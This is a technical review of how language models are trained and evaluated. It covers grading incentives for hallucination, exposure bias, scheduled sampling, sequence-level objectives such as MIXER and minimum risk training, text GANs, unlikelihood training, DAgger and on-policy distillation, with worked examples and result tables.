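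OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* stresses that hallucinations are avoidable, because later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist because of how models are usually graded. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average (0.1 points) than admitting uncertainty. The researchers developed this argument further in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026).

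Their alternative is to set a confidence threshold $t$ and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With a chance $p$ of being right, answering is worth

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, while one with a 60% chance loses 0.6.

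Kalai and colleagues' account explains why a model would answer when it should abstain, but not why its token probabilities would be too high. A model may guess rather than abstain and still assign its guesses low probabilities, just as a student who leaves no exam question blank may know which answers are guesses.

### How often leading models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a factual-question test that penalises wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued, much as Kalai and colleagues did, that scoring without a penalty encourages models to attempt every question. The firm's "hallucination rate" measures how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, among the questions it failed to answer correctly.

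The rates differ widely between models. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra guessed on 51% of such questions at its maximum effort setting, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. An Artificial Analysis ranking that also included GPT-6 Astra listed rates of 12% and 13% for G9v3-3B and G9v3-39A5B.

Chat models all start by training on next-token prediction. If that alone determined how often they guessed, they should guess at fairly similar rates. The differences between their rates suggest that developers' later choices matter a lot, including what they reward and whether they teach a model to abstain.

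Rates can also change quickly within one company's models, as they did between OpenAI's two. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported a similar drop, of 38 percentage points, from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Benchmark scoring may also encourage overconfidence by rewarding guesses. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience 10% of the weight in the company's overall index and avoiding hallucination 5%. Consider a model that answers 60% of the questions correctly, gets half of the rest wrong and declines to answer the others. With these weights, answering one more question would raise its expected index score only if its chance of being right were above about 77%. If only accuracy counted, any chance above zero would be enough.

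The spread can't prove that post-training is the cause, because the models also differ in their size, their training data and what they know.

The hallucination rate also does not measure calibration. Suppose a model is 50% confident in every answer, is right half the time and never abstains. Its calibration is perfect, but its hallucination rate is 100%, because it gave a wrong answer to every question it didn't get right, rather than abstaining. A very low rate can be just as misleading, because a model can achieve it by declining to answer almost everything. The lowest rate in the Artificial Analysis ranking was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

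In a small study, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (October 2026) asked six models to match three short texts to the age and sex of their writers. The study shows how far stated confidence and guessing can diverge.

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% |
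| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% |

The study used only three texts, too few to establish how well calibrated these models are in general. But GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence in this study was almost equal to its accuracy, even though it guessed on 92% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly in Artificial Analysis' test. The tasks are very different, but the results are compatible, because a model can estimate its chance of being right reasonably well and still answer when that chance is low.

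## Training with predicted tokens and whole-sequence scores

Starting in 2015, researchers tried to remove exposure bias by changing how they trained models. Some methods put the model's own tokens into the training prefixes, and others scored whole generated sequences. Many of these methods raised benchmark scores, but almost no experiments showed that reducing exposure bias caused the gains. Developers kept using teacher forcing for large-scale pretraining.

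### Scheduled sampling

Scheduled sampling changes the prefix that the network sees during training. Before each prediction, the algorithm gives the network the correct previous token with probability $\epsilon$, and otherwise a token drawn from the network's own predictions. In both cases, the loss still depends on the probability the network gives to the next token of the human text.

The share of correct tokens falls as the network improves. Bengio and colleagues proposed three schedules for training step $i$, with constants $k$ and $c$ chosen to suit the task:

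- Linear: $\epsilon_i = \max(\epsilon_{\min},\, k - ci)$
- Exponential: $\epsilon_i = k^i$, with $k$ below 1
- Inverse sigmoid: $\epsilon_i = k / (k + e^{i/k})$, with $k$ at least 1

With $k = 1{,}000$, the inverse sigmoid schedule uses correct tokens 99.9% of the time at the start, 50% after about 6,900 training steps and 4% after 10,000. The random choice between the correct token and the model's own prediction has to be made separately for each token. Making it once per caption gave results as poor as training with no correct tokens.

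| Task | Measure | Teacher forcing | Scheduled sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions | BLEU-4, higher is better | 28.8 | 30.6 |
| Sentence structure | F1, higher is better | 86.5 | 88.1 |
| Speech recognition | Frame errors, lower is better | 46.0% | 34.5% |

A captioning system trained this way came first in the 2015 MSCOCO challenge, but a control experiment suggests that part of the gain was ordinary regularisation. Bengio and colleagues replaced correct words with words picked uniformly at random, unlike the mistakes a trained network makes. This still raised BLEU-4 to 29.2, about a fifth of the full improvement, and raised CIDEr, another measure of overlap with human captions, by just over half of its full improvement. On the sentence-structure task, which had only 40,000 training examples, the researchers said it was unclear whether the method had reduced overfitting or the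 mismatch between training and generation.

The speech experiment is more informative because it measured errors with both correct and predicted prefixes. The network had to label each short slice of a recording with a speech sound. It mislabelled 15.0% of slices in validation recordings when given the correct earlier labels, and 46.0% in test recordings when using its own. Neighbouring slices usually share a label, so under teacher forcing the network learned to rely on the previous label and neglect the audio. This resembles the copying shortcut in the path-star task.

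A network trained only on its own predicted labels had error rates of 34.6% and 35.8%, so the gap between them had almost disappeared. This training reduced exposure bias, but Bengio and colleagues concluded that it did so by teaching the network to get what it could from the audio and effectively ignore its earlier labels.

### Why the objective favours ignoring the prefix

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proved that this outcome is built into the method. For texts of two tokens, the scheduled sampling objective, with unlimited data, is

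$$
\begin{aligned}
D_{\text{SS}} = {} & D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p(w_1) \,\|\, p_\theta(w_1)\bigr) \\
& + \epsilon\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p}\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p(w_2 \mid z) \,\|\, p_\theta(w_2 \mid z)\bigr) \\
& + (1-\epsilon)\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_\theta}\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p(w_2) \,\|\, p_\theta(w_2 \mid z)\bigr)
\end{aligned}
$$

When $\epsilon = 1$, the first two terms are ordinary maximum likelihood. In the third term, the model draws the first token $z$ itself, but the target is the second token of a human text that may begin with a different token. The model's token gives no information about the target, so the best prediction is $p(w_2)$, the overall frequency of each second token. As $\epsilon$ approaches zero, the best solution becomes $p(w_1)\,p(w_2)$, in which the second token doesn't depend on the first.

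Suppose that half the texts in a corpus are "AA" and half are "BB". After a correct "A", the target is always "A". After an "A" that the model has drawn, the target is "A" only half the time, because half the human texts are "BB". The best probability for "A" after "A" is therefore

$$\epsilon + \frac{1-\epsilon}{2} = \frac{1+\epsilon}{2}$$

This is 100% under teacher forcing, 75% when half the tokens are correct, and 50% when none are. In the last case, a perfectly trained model would write "AB" or "BA" half the time, although neither is in the corpus. More data and a larger model can't fix this problem, which statisticians call inconsistency, because the training loss is no longer lowest when the model matches human text.

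Ranzato and colleagues illustrate the same fault with the reference "I took a long walk". If the model has written "I took a walk", the next target is the reference's fifth word, "walk" again. DAgger avoids this with expert corrections, but Ranzato and colleagues point out that for text there is generally no practical way to compute the best next word after an arbitrary mistake.

Huszár could only guess why an inconsistent method had won a competition. One suggestion was that training had stopped before reaching the bad optimum and had happened to improve the model along the way. The tasks may also have helped, since captioning networks receive an image and speech networks receive a recording. Ignoring the prefix therefore harms them less than it would harm a model with no other input.

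A comparison on unprompted news sentences fits this explanation. In *Rethinking Exposure Bias in Adversarial Language Modeling* (2019), Xu, Zhang and colleagues measured how much generated sentences overlapped with real ones. Scheduled sampling scored lower than teacher forcing on both news corpora, with 12.1 against 15.4 on the first and 6.2 against 9.6 on the second. The paper didn't test whether the models trained with scheduled sampling had used their prefixes less, so the cause is uncertain.

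### Two passes through a transformer

Later versions of scheduled sampling run the decoder twice to keep the transformer's speed advantage. In *Recovery Should Never Deviate from Ground Truth*, He, Sun and colleagues (2024) credit this procedure to Mihaylova and Martins. In the first pass, the model receives the correct prefixes and makes all its predictions in parallel. The algorithm then swaps some of these predictions into the text and trains the model on the result in the second pass.

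Two parallel passes are much faster than hundreds of sequential steps, but the mixed prefixes are less realistic because every substituted token was predicted from a correct prefix. The model therefore trains on isolated errors rather than on long passages in which it has continued its own mistakes.

A 2021 variant by Liu and colleagues chooses where to make the swaps based on the probability the model gave the correct token. If that probability is 0.9 or less, the correct token stays. Between 0.9 and 0.95, the model's prediction replaces it, and above 0.95, a random word from the same sentence does. The idea is that a model needs practice with errors only where it has already learned the correct continuation.

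He, Sun and colleagues identified a side effect of all such training. Teaching a model to return to the reference after a wrong token raises the probability of the reference's later words in that flawed sentence. The flawed sentence as a whole may then become more probable than the correct one, and beam search may choose it. Their method adds a penalty whenever the next reference token $y_i$ is nearly as probable after a wrong token $\hat{y}_{i-1}$ as after the correct one, or more so:

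$$\max\bigl\{0,\; \rho + \log p_\theta(y_i \mid \dots, \hat{y}_{i-1}) - \log p_\theta(y_i \mid \dots, y_{i-1})\bigr\}$$

The margin $\rho$ is 0.01, so the model avoids the penalty only if the probability after the wrong token is at most 99% of the probability after the correct one. A second penalty encourages recovery, and the rest of the loss is ordinary teacher forcing. The target after a wrong token is still the reference token, so the method limits the harm from unsuitable targets but doesn't replace them.

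The table gives BLEU scores for transformers with about 60 million parameters. The last two methods train on whole sequences.

| Training | German–English | Russian–English | English–Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 27.57 | 30.15 | 15.87 |
| Scheduled sampling, two passes | 27.78 | 30.44 | 16.78 |
| Liu and colleagues' variant | 27.86 | 30.59 | 17.10 |
| The 2024 method | 28.10 | 30.59 | 17.35 |
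| MIXER | 27.84 | 30.03 | 17.65 |
| Minimum risk training | 27.41 | 30.39 | 17.15 |

The measurements by He, Sun and colleagues give little support to their conclusion that their method mitigates exposure bias. They inserted the model's most probable wrong token after correct German–English prefixes and counted how often the model's top choice for the next token then differed from the reference. The rate fell only from 0.277 to 0.275 per token. In a single-run comparison, the recovery penalty alone lowered BLEU from 27.57 to 27.23, the other penalty alone raised it to 27.82, and both together raised it to 28.48. For English–Russian, each penalty helped by itself. The combination works, but better recovery doesn't seem to be the main reason.

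### Rewarding whole sequences

Sequence-level training avoids the problem of the wrong target by having no target for each token. The model writes a complete text, and a score for the whole text determines how its parameters change. Ranzato and colleagues used REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning algorithm from 1992, to minimise the negative expected reward:

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{w \sim p_\theta}\bigl[r(w)\bigr]$$

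The reward $r(w)$ can be any score, including ones such as BLEU that have no gradient of their own. If $o_t$ is the list of scores that the model turns into probabilities at step $t$, the gradient for one sampled text is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_t} = \bigl(r(w) - \bar{r}_t\bigr)\bigl(p_\theta(\cdot \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}) - \mathbf{1}(w_t)\bigr)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}(w_t)$ is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for all others, and $\bar{r}_t$ is an estimate of the usual reward. The second bracket is the gradient of ordinary likelihood training, with the model's own token in place of the one from the human-written text. The sign of the first bracket determines whether training makes the sampled token more or less probable. Suppose the model gave its token a probability of 0.2, the text received a reward of 0.5, and the usual reward is 0.3. The gradient for that token's score is (0.5 − 0.3)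 × (0.2 − 1) = −0.16, and training moves against the gradient, so the token becomes more probable. If the reward had been 0.1, the gradient would be +0.16 and the token would become less probable.

REINFORCE never worked on its own in these experiments. With about 10,000 words to choose from at every step, an untrained network almost never produces anything that gets a useful reward. Ranzato and colleagues therefore started with teacher forcing in a method they called MIXER. After this initial training, they applied REINFORCE to only the last two or three words of each sentence and likelihood training to the rest. They then extended the REINFORCE part by two or three words at a time until it covered the whole sentence.

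| Task | Measure | Teacher forcing | Scheduled sampling | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | ROUGE-2 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 16.2 |
| Translation | BLEU-4 | 17.7 | 20.1 | 20.7 |
| Image captions | BLEU-4 | 27.8 | 28.2 | 29.2 |

MIXER had the best score on all three tasks, but each model was trained on the measure later used to evaluate it. On headlines, training on ROUGE-2, which measures how many of the reference's word pairs appear in the output, lowered BLEU from 8.2 to 5.8. That drop is hard to explain if the model had simply become better at continuing its own text. Training on BLEU raised BLEU to 9.3 and ROUGE-2 to 15.1, so not all of the improvement was specific to the chosen measure. MIXER changed both the prefixes and the objective, and these results suggest that the objective was an important part of the gain.

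The method was also hard to use. *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (2016) found it very sensitive to the switching schedule and the learning rate, partly because every word in a sentence shares the same reward, whether it helped or not. That paper estimated a reward for each word by completing the partial sentence several times and averaging the scores. Self-critical training, which *Neural Abstractive Text Summarization with Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2018) describes as a steadier successor, uses the reward of the model's greedy output as the baseline, so a sampled text becomes more probable only if it scores higher than that output.

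### Minimum risk training

REINFORCE learns from one sampled text at a time. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, compared many translations of the same sentence. They drew up to 100 candidates from the model, added the reference, and minimised the expected loss, or risk:

$$R(\theta) = \sum_{y \in S} Q(y)\,\Delta(y, y^*), \qquad Q(y) = \frac{p_\theta(y)^\alpha}{\sum_{y' \in S} p_\theta(y')^\alpha}$$

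$S$ is the set of candidates, $y^*$ is the reference, and $\Delta$ is a loss such as negative BLEU. The constant $\alpha$ controls how sharply $Q$ concentrates on probable candidates. Training lowers the risk by shifting probability towards better candidates. For example, if three candidates have losses of −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5 and the model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the risk is −0.50. Moving the probabilities to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 lowers it to −0.83.

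Minimum risk training improved on teacher forcing by 5.2 to 7.2 BLEU points on five Chinese–English test sets, but by only 1.4 points for English–French and 1.6 for English–German. Two people compared 100 pairs of Chinese–English translations without knowing which system had produced them. They preferred minimum risk training in about 54% of cases and teacher forcing in about 23%, so the higher scores were not just the result of a flaw in BLEU.

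The results still depended heavily on the choice of loss. Training on negative BLEU improved all three measures that Shen, Cheng and colleagues checked. Training on translation error rate reduced that rate from 60.9 to 53.8, but left BLEU slightly lower than under teacher forcing. Both versions trained the model on its own translations, so doing that did not guarantee improvement on every measure.

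The big early gains have also not carried over to later models. In He, Sun and colleagues' 2024 comparison, minimum risk training slightly lowered BLEU for German–English and raised it by 1.3 points for English–Russian. They used only four candidates per sentence and one training run, so their comparison isn't a close replication of the early work. They also report that researchers disagree about whether minimum risk training and MIXER optimise the expected reward. The strongest evidence for a link with exposure bias is still Wang and Sennrich's finding that minimum risk training reduced hallucinations on unfamiliar material, but that experiment also did not separate the effect of training on predicted tokens from the effect of scoring whole sequences.

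### Professor forcing and text GANs

Adversarial methods replace the fixed score with a second network. In professor forcing, this network, the discriminator, receives the hidden states and outputs of a recurrent generator and estimates whether the generator was following human data or its own output. The generator trains on the usual likelihood loss plus a penalty for being found out:

$$L_{\text{generator}} = -\log p_\theta(w) - \log D(b)$$

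Here $w$ is a human sequence, $b$ is the generator's hidden states and outputs when it runs freely, and $D(b)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that $b$ came from teacher forcing. Lamb and colleagues had to keep the two networks balanced, so they ignored the discriminator's signal when its accuracy was below 75% and stopped training the discriminator when its accuracy passed 99%.

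Professor forcing is the only early remedy whose inventors measured the mismatch directly as well as the results. In the singing-voice experiment, the average distance between hidden states in training and in generation fell from 22.8 to 16.4, and listeners rated the samples 2.2 out of 3, compared with 1.3 for teacher forcing. Long outputs benefited most, as one would expect if the method reduced accumulating errors. When networks trained on 50 steps of handwriting generated 1,000, people preferred the professor-forcing samples in 77% of comparisons. Lamb and colleagues saw no difference in speech when training sequences were shorter than 100 steps.

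On text, character-level loss fell only slightly, from 1.50 to 1.48 bits per character, and word-level prediction did not improve. This gain can't come from less exposure bias, because the test supplied correct prefixes. Lamb and colleagues describe the effect as regularisation.

A text GAN (generative adversarial network) applies the same adversarial training to finished sentences. The discriminator learns to distinguish human sentences from generated ones, and the generator learns to produce sentences that the discriminator classifies as human. Words are discrete, so the discriminator's gradient can't pass back through them to the generator. SeqGAN, the best-known early version, therefore used REINFORCE with the discriminator's score as the reward. The generator conditions on its own words during this adversarial training, as it does in use, so this part of its training has no exposure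 bias.

Researchers first judged these models mostly by quality and neglected diversity. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated the problem on a synthetic task whose true distribution was known. The best GAN had a loss of 6.91, compared with 9.40 for an ordinary likelihood-trained model. Lowering the ordinary model's temperature almost to zero cut its loss to 4.58, but it then wrote the same sentence every time.

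They therefore compared the models over a range of temperatures. The figures below are for news sentences. Self-BLEU-5 measures how much the generated sentences overlap with one another.

| Model | BLEU-5, higher is better | Self-BLEU-5, lower is better |
|---|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

The likelihood-trained model beat LeakGAN on both measures. SeqGAN's sentences were more varied but much worse, and the likelihood-trained model had the better trade-off between quality and variety across the full range of temperatures. It also had only a sixth as many tuning trials as the researchers' own GAN. The researchers found that adversarial training sharply reduced the generator's entropy, so GANs may have looked better in earlier results because they were in effect running at a lower temperature.

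Caccia and colleagues concluded that exposure bias was less of a problem than the difficulty of training GANs. Exposure bias could still be serious, since a method that removes it may perform worse overall because it trains badly. The result does undermine the argument that GANs' higher quality scores showed exposure bias to be the main cause of poor text.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues tried to test the link by having models complete sentences from news articles. As the openings they were given grew longer, the GANs' completions lost less quality than those of models trained with teacher forcing or scheduled sampling, particularly for sentences outside the training data. They took this as a sign that GANs suffer less from exposure bias. But people had written all the openings, so the test measured how well the models generalise to new human text, not how well they continue their own text.

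### Unlikelihood training

Unlikelihood training keeps the likelihood objective and adds a penalty for tokens that the model should avoid. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, aimed it at repetition. For a set $C_t$ of unwanted tokens at step $t$, the loss is

$$L_t = -\log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\bigl(1 - p_\theta(c \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})\bigr)$$

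The constant $\alpha$ weights the penalty. With $\alpha = 1$, an unwanted token with probability 0.01 adds 0.01 to the loss, one with 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with 0.9 adds 2.3. In the token-level version, the prefix is human text and the unwanted tokens are all the words already in it, except the correct next word. In the sequence-level version, the model continues a 50-word prefix with 100 words of its own, and the penalty applies to each word that belongs to a repeated four-word sequence.

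Welleck and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia text. The sequence-level version needed only 1,500 more updates, half of them ordinary. They measured repetition as the share of four-word sequences in a continuation that had already appeared earlier in the same continuation.

| Training | Repetition, greedy decoding | Repetition, beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.6 |
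| Token-level penalty | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.9 |
| Sequence-level penalty | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.4 |
| Both penalties | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.7 |
| Human text | 0.6% | 0.6% | – |

Models with nearly the same perplexity can therefore differ greatly in how much they repeat themselves. With beam search, crowd workers preferred the model trained with both penalties to the likelihood-trained one in 82% of comparisons. They preferred it to top-p sampling from the likelihood-trained model in 59%, which was not statistically significant, although a small group of language researchers did so in 83%.

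Welleck and colleagues blame the likelihood objective itself, partly because the excess repetition is present even after human-written prefixes. Given those prefixes, the model's most probable next word had already appeared in the previous 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the actual next word. Exposure bias can't explain that difference. But the difference doesn't prove that the model's probabilities are wrong, because even a perfect model's top choice would be a common word more often than the actual next word is.

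The two penalties come closer to separating causes than most of these experiments do. The token-level version removed about a third of the repetition under greedy decoding without training on generated text, so a gain of that size did not require on-policy training. The sequence-level version removed more than two-thirds, but it penalised the same four-word repeats that the test counted, while the token-level version penalised single words. A fair comparison would apply the four-word penalty to both human and generated prefixes.

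### Why pretraining kept teacher forcing

Training time was one reason, and transformers made generating text during training relatively slower. In 2015, with recurrent networks, Shen, Cheng and colleagues could process 13,000 batches an hour with minimum risk training and 20,000 with teacher forcing. In He, Sun and colleagues' 2024 experiments with transformers, one pass through the data took about half an hour with two-pass methods, 10 hours with MIXER and 14 hours with minimum risk training. *InitialGAN* (2022) describes the first text GAN to beat likelihood training without pretraining, but lists the lack of parallel training as a limit on its use with large datasets.

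Most of the methods also needed a model first trained with teacher forcing, which they could refine but could not replace as the way the model learns the language. MIXER failed without this initial training, minimum risk training took much longer when it started from random parameters, and most text GANs began with likelihood pretraining.

Whole-sequence scores are also hard to use on pretraining data. A translation can be compared with a reference, but most web text was not written in response to a specific input. The first half of an article has many good continuations, so a model's BLEU score against the actual second half would mostly reflect whether it happened to choose the same subject. Maximum likelihood training needs no such score, and with enough data and a flexible enough model, its optimum is the true data distribution, unlike that of scheduled sampling.

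Finally, simpler measures reduced some of the symptoms. Sampling stopped most repetition loops, a lower temperature gave likelihood-trained models the quality that researchers had built GANs to achieve, and larger models fitted human text better. None of this showed that exposure bias was harmless, but it left little reason to use extra computation on an uncertain remedy throughout pretraining. The lasting part of this work was MIXER's order of training, which developers now follow on a far larger scale. They train a model on likelihood first and then on rewards for its own text.

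## Training on the model's own outputs

Scheduled sampling put a model's own tokens into the training text but kept the next word of the human text as the target, even where that word no longer fitted the preceding text. Current methods replace that target with feedback on what the model has written, from an expert, a second model or a program that checks answers. Developers apply these methods in post-training, after pretraining with teacher forcing.

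### DAgger

Ross and colleagues designed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, for learners that copy an expert. It works in rounds:

1. The expert does the task, and the learner trains on a recording of what the expert did in each situation.
2. The learner does the task. For every situation it reaches, including those that follow its own mistakes, the expert supplies the right action.
3. These new examples join the old ones, and a new learner trains on the whole collection.
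4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and a validation test picks the best learner of the series.

One test used a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. Training on more laps by a human driver did not reduce the falls, because the laps were much alike and didn't teach the learner to recover from mistakes. With DAgger, which added one lap per round, the learner almost never fell off after five rounds and never after fifteen. In Super Mario Bros., a learner trained only on the expert's play kept getting stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them and its play contained no examples of getting free.

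The test closest to text generation was handwriting recognition, in which a program reads a word letter by letter and uses its previous prediction as a clue. Accuracy was 82% without this clue, 83.6% after training on correct previous letters, and 85.5% with DAgger. The gain was probably small because the program can identify most letters from the image alone, and a wrong letter changes only a small part of the next input.

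DAgger also comes with a guarantee. Let $\epsilon_N$ be the lowest average loss that any single available model could have had on all the situations collected in $N$ rounds. If $N$ is large enough, at least one learner's extra cost over $T$ steps is no more than

$$uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert then takes over. The cost therefore grows only in proportion to length if mistakes are recoverable and some available model fits the collected situations. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have. And Rohatgi and colleagues' lower bound shows that some methods that train on the learner's own prefixes can still fall further behind with length when no model fits.

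### On-policy distillation

To apply DAgger to text, someone would have to supply a good next token after every prefix the model generates. People can't do this at scale, but another language model can, because it assigns next-token probabilities after any prefix. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, built on this idea. The student writes an answer to a prompt, the teacher computes its own next-token probabilities at every position of that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The loss is

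$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D\bigl(p_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}),\; p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr) \right]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the student's answer, $y_{<t}$ the part of it before position $t$, $p_T$ the teacher and $D$ a divergence such as KL.

The target now fits the prefix the student generated. If the student generates "A", a teacher that has learned the corpus of "AA" and "BB" would always give "A" as the next target, whereas scheduled sampling sometimes gave "B". A student that matches the teacher after every prefix has zero loss, so the method avoids scheduled sampling's inconsistency.

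Training treats the student's answer as fixed data, even though changing the parameters would also change the answer. Agarwal and colleagues found that this keeps training stable and computationally efficient. The disadvantage is that the loss at each token reflects only how well the student matches the teacher at that step, not how that token affects the rest of the answer. The student must also already write reasonably well, so they started from students that had been through supervised fine-tuning.

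The teacher had about 3 billion parameters and the students between 77 million and 800 million. On average, the students improved 2.1 times as much as with the usual distillation methods on summarisation, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic. On summarisation, the smallest student needed only 5% of the articles, and none of the human summaries, to beat supervised distillation on the full dataset.

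### Forward and reverse KL

The results depend partly on the direction of the KL divergence. Forward KL, $D_{\text{KL}}(p_T \,\|\, p_\theta)$, averages the log ratio of the two models' probabilities over the teacher's distribution. Reverse KL, $D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_T)$, averages it over the student's. Suppose that a teacher continues "The film was" in one of three ways, and that two students each match it imperfectly:

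| | "funny" | "moving" | "Tuesday" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.002 | – | – |
| Broad student | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Narrow student | 0.900 | 0.098 | 0.002 | 0.52 | 0.37 |

Forward KL is lower for the broad student, although a fifth of its sentences would be nonsense. Reverse KL is lower for the narrow student, which avoids the nonsense but gives "funny" almost twice the teacher's probability. Reverse KL weights each word by the student's probability, so it penalises using a bad word much more than neglecting a good one. A student that could copy the teacher exactly would reach zero on both measures, so the choice between them matters most when the student is too small to do so or stops training early.

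Reverse KL may therefore replace one source of overconfidence with another. Even after training with feedback on its own text, the narrow student assigns a far higher probability to "funny" than its teacher does.

*MiniLLM* (2023), by Gu and colleagues, applies reverse KL to whole texts. This leads to on-policy training automatically, as the chain rule shows:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_T) = \sum_x \pi_\theta(x)\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_T(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)$$

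The weight $\pi_\theta(x)$ is now the probability that the student's text, rather than a human's, begins with $x$. In the corpus of "AAA" and "BBB", the weight of "AB" therefore rises from zero to 0.01 for the model that switched letters 2% of the time. Unlike Agarwal and colleagues' method, *MiniLLM* also accounts for how each token affects the rest of the text. According to Agarwal and colleagues, this made its training less stable and required several workarounds.

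*Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) reports that later methods have mostly favoured reverse KL because it gave better results, but that reverse KL concentrates learning on the teacher's dominant choices when the vocabulary is large and the student is much smaller than the teacher. When Agarwal and colleagues moved from forward towards reverse KL, the student's summaries became less varied, though often better when sampled at full temperature.

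Jang, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Stable On-Policy Distillation through Adaptive Target Reformulation*, point out that the gradient of forward KL contains the ratio $p_T/p_\theta$, which explodes when the teacher gives a high probability to a token that the student gives almost none. They measured values above ten million early in training. But this ratio is the gradient with respect to the student's probability. The gradient with respect to the scores that the network turns into probabilities is the difference between the two probabilities, which can't exceed 1, so the large ratios may be less dangerous in practice than they appear.

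### Cheaper versions of the loss

A vocabulary can contain more than a hundred thousand tokens, and comparing all their probabilities at every position is expensive. The cheapest alternative looks only at the token the student sampled, $y_t$, and uses

$$\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

as a penalty. If the student gave the token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the penalty is 3.9. If the teacher gives it 0.6, the penalty is −0.18, a small reward. On average over the student's samples, this equals the reverse KL, but any single sample is a noisy estimate.

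A compromise is to compare the two models only on the teacher's $k$ most probable tokens, after rescaling each model's probabilities for those tokens to add up to one. Huang and Wei (2026), in *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation*, show that the rescaling hides a serious error. If the teacher gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the student gives them 0.3 each, the two models look identical after rescaling, although 40% of the student's probability is on other tokens.

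In their experiments with $k = 16$, the probability outside the teacher's top tokens rose steadily during training. For one 7-billion-parameter student, accuracy on the MATH500 problems ended at 68.8%, against 74.6% for the single-token version. Adding one entry to cover all the remaining tokens raised accuracy to 77.9%. Without that entry, the model becomes less certain as its text gets worse, which is the opposite of the narrow student's failure. On-policy training can therefore raise or lower the model's confidence, depending on details of the loss.

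Huang and Wei say that comparing the teacher and student over the whole vocabulary is too resource-intensive for large models, but DeepSeek seems to have done it for V4. According to VESSL AI, an infrastructure vendor, DeepSeek used reverse KL over the whole vocabulary and stored the teacher's hidden states to make this practical.

### Compute and accuracy

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) quotes the best-known figures, which come from the technical report for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. All three versions below started with supervised distillation. AIME is a mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

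| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised distillation only | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better results with a tenth of the compute, measured in GPU hours, but that figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher. A laboratory without a stronger model to copy can't save compute this way.

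Thinking Machines Lab then ran its own version with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. Supervised training on 400,000 prompts brought the student to 60% on AIME 2024, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised that to 70%. By extrapolation, supervised training alone would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach 70%. Based on that extrapolation, on-policy distillation used about one-ninth as much compute if the teacher-written answers already existed, and one-thirtieth as much if the teacher still had to generate them.

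In another test, the student trained on 5,120 sampled answers to a single mathematics problem and roughly matched its teacher on AIME. Most of what it learned must have come from the teacher's probabilities, because one problem covers very little mathematics.

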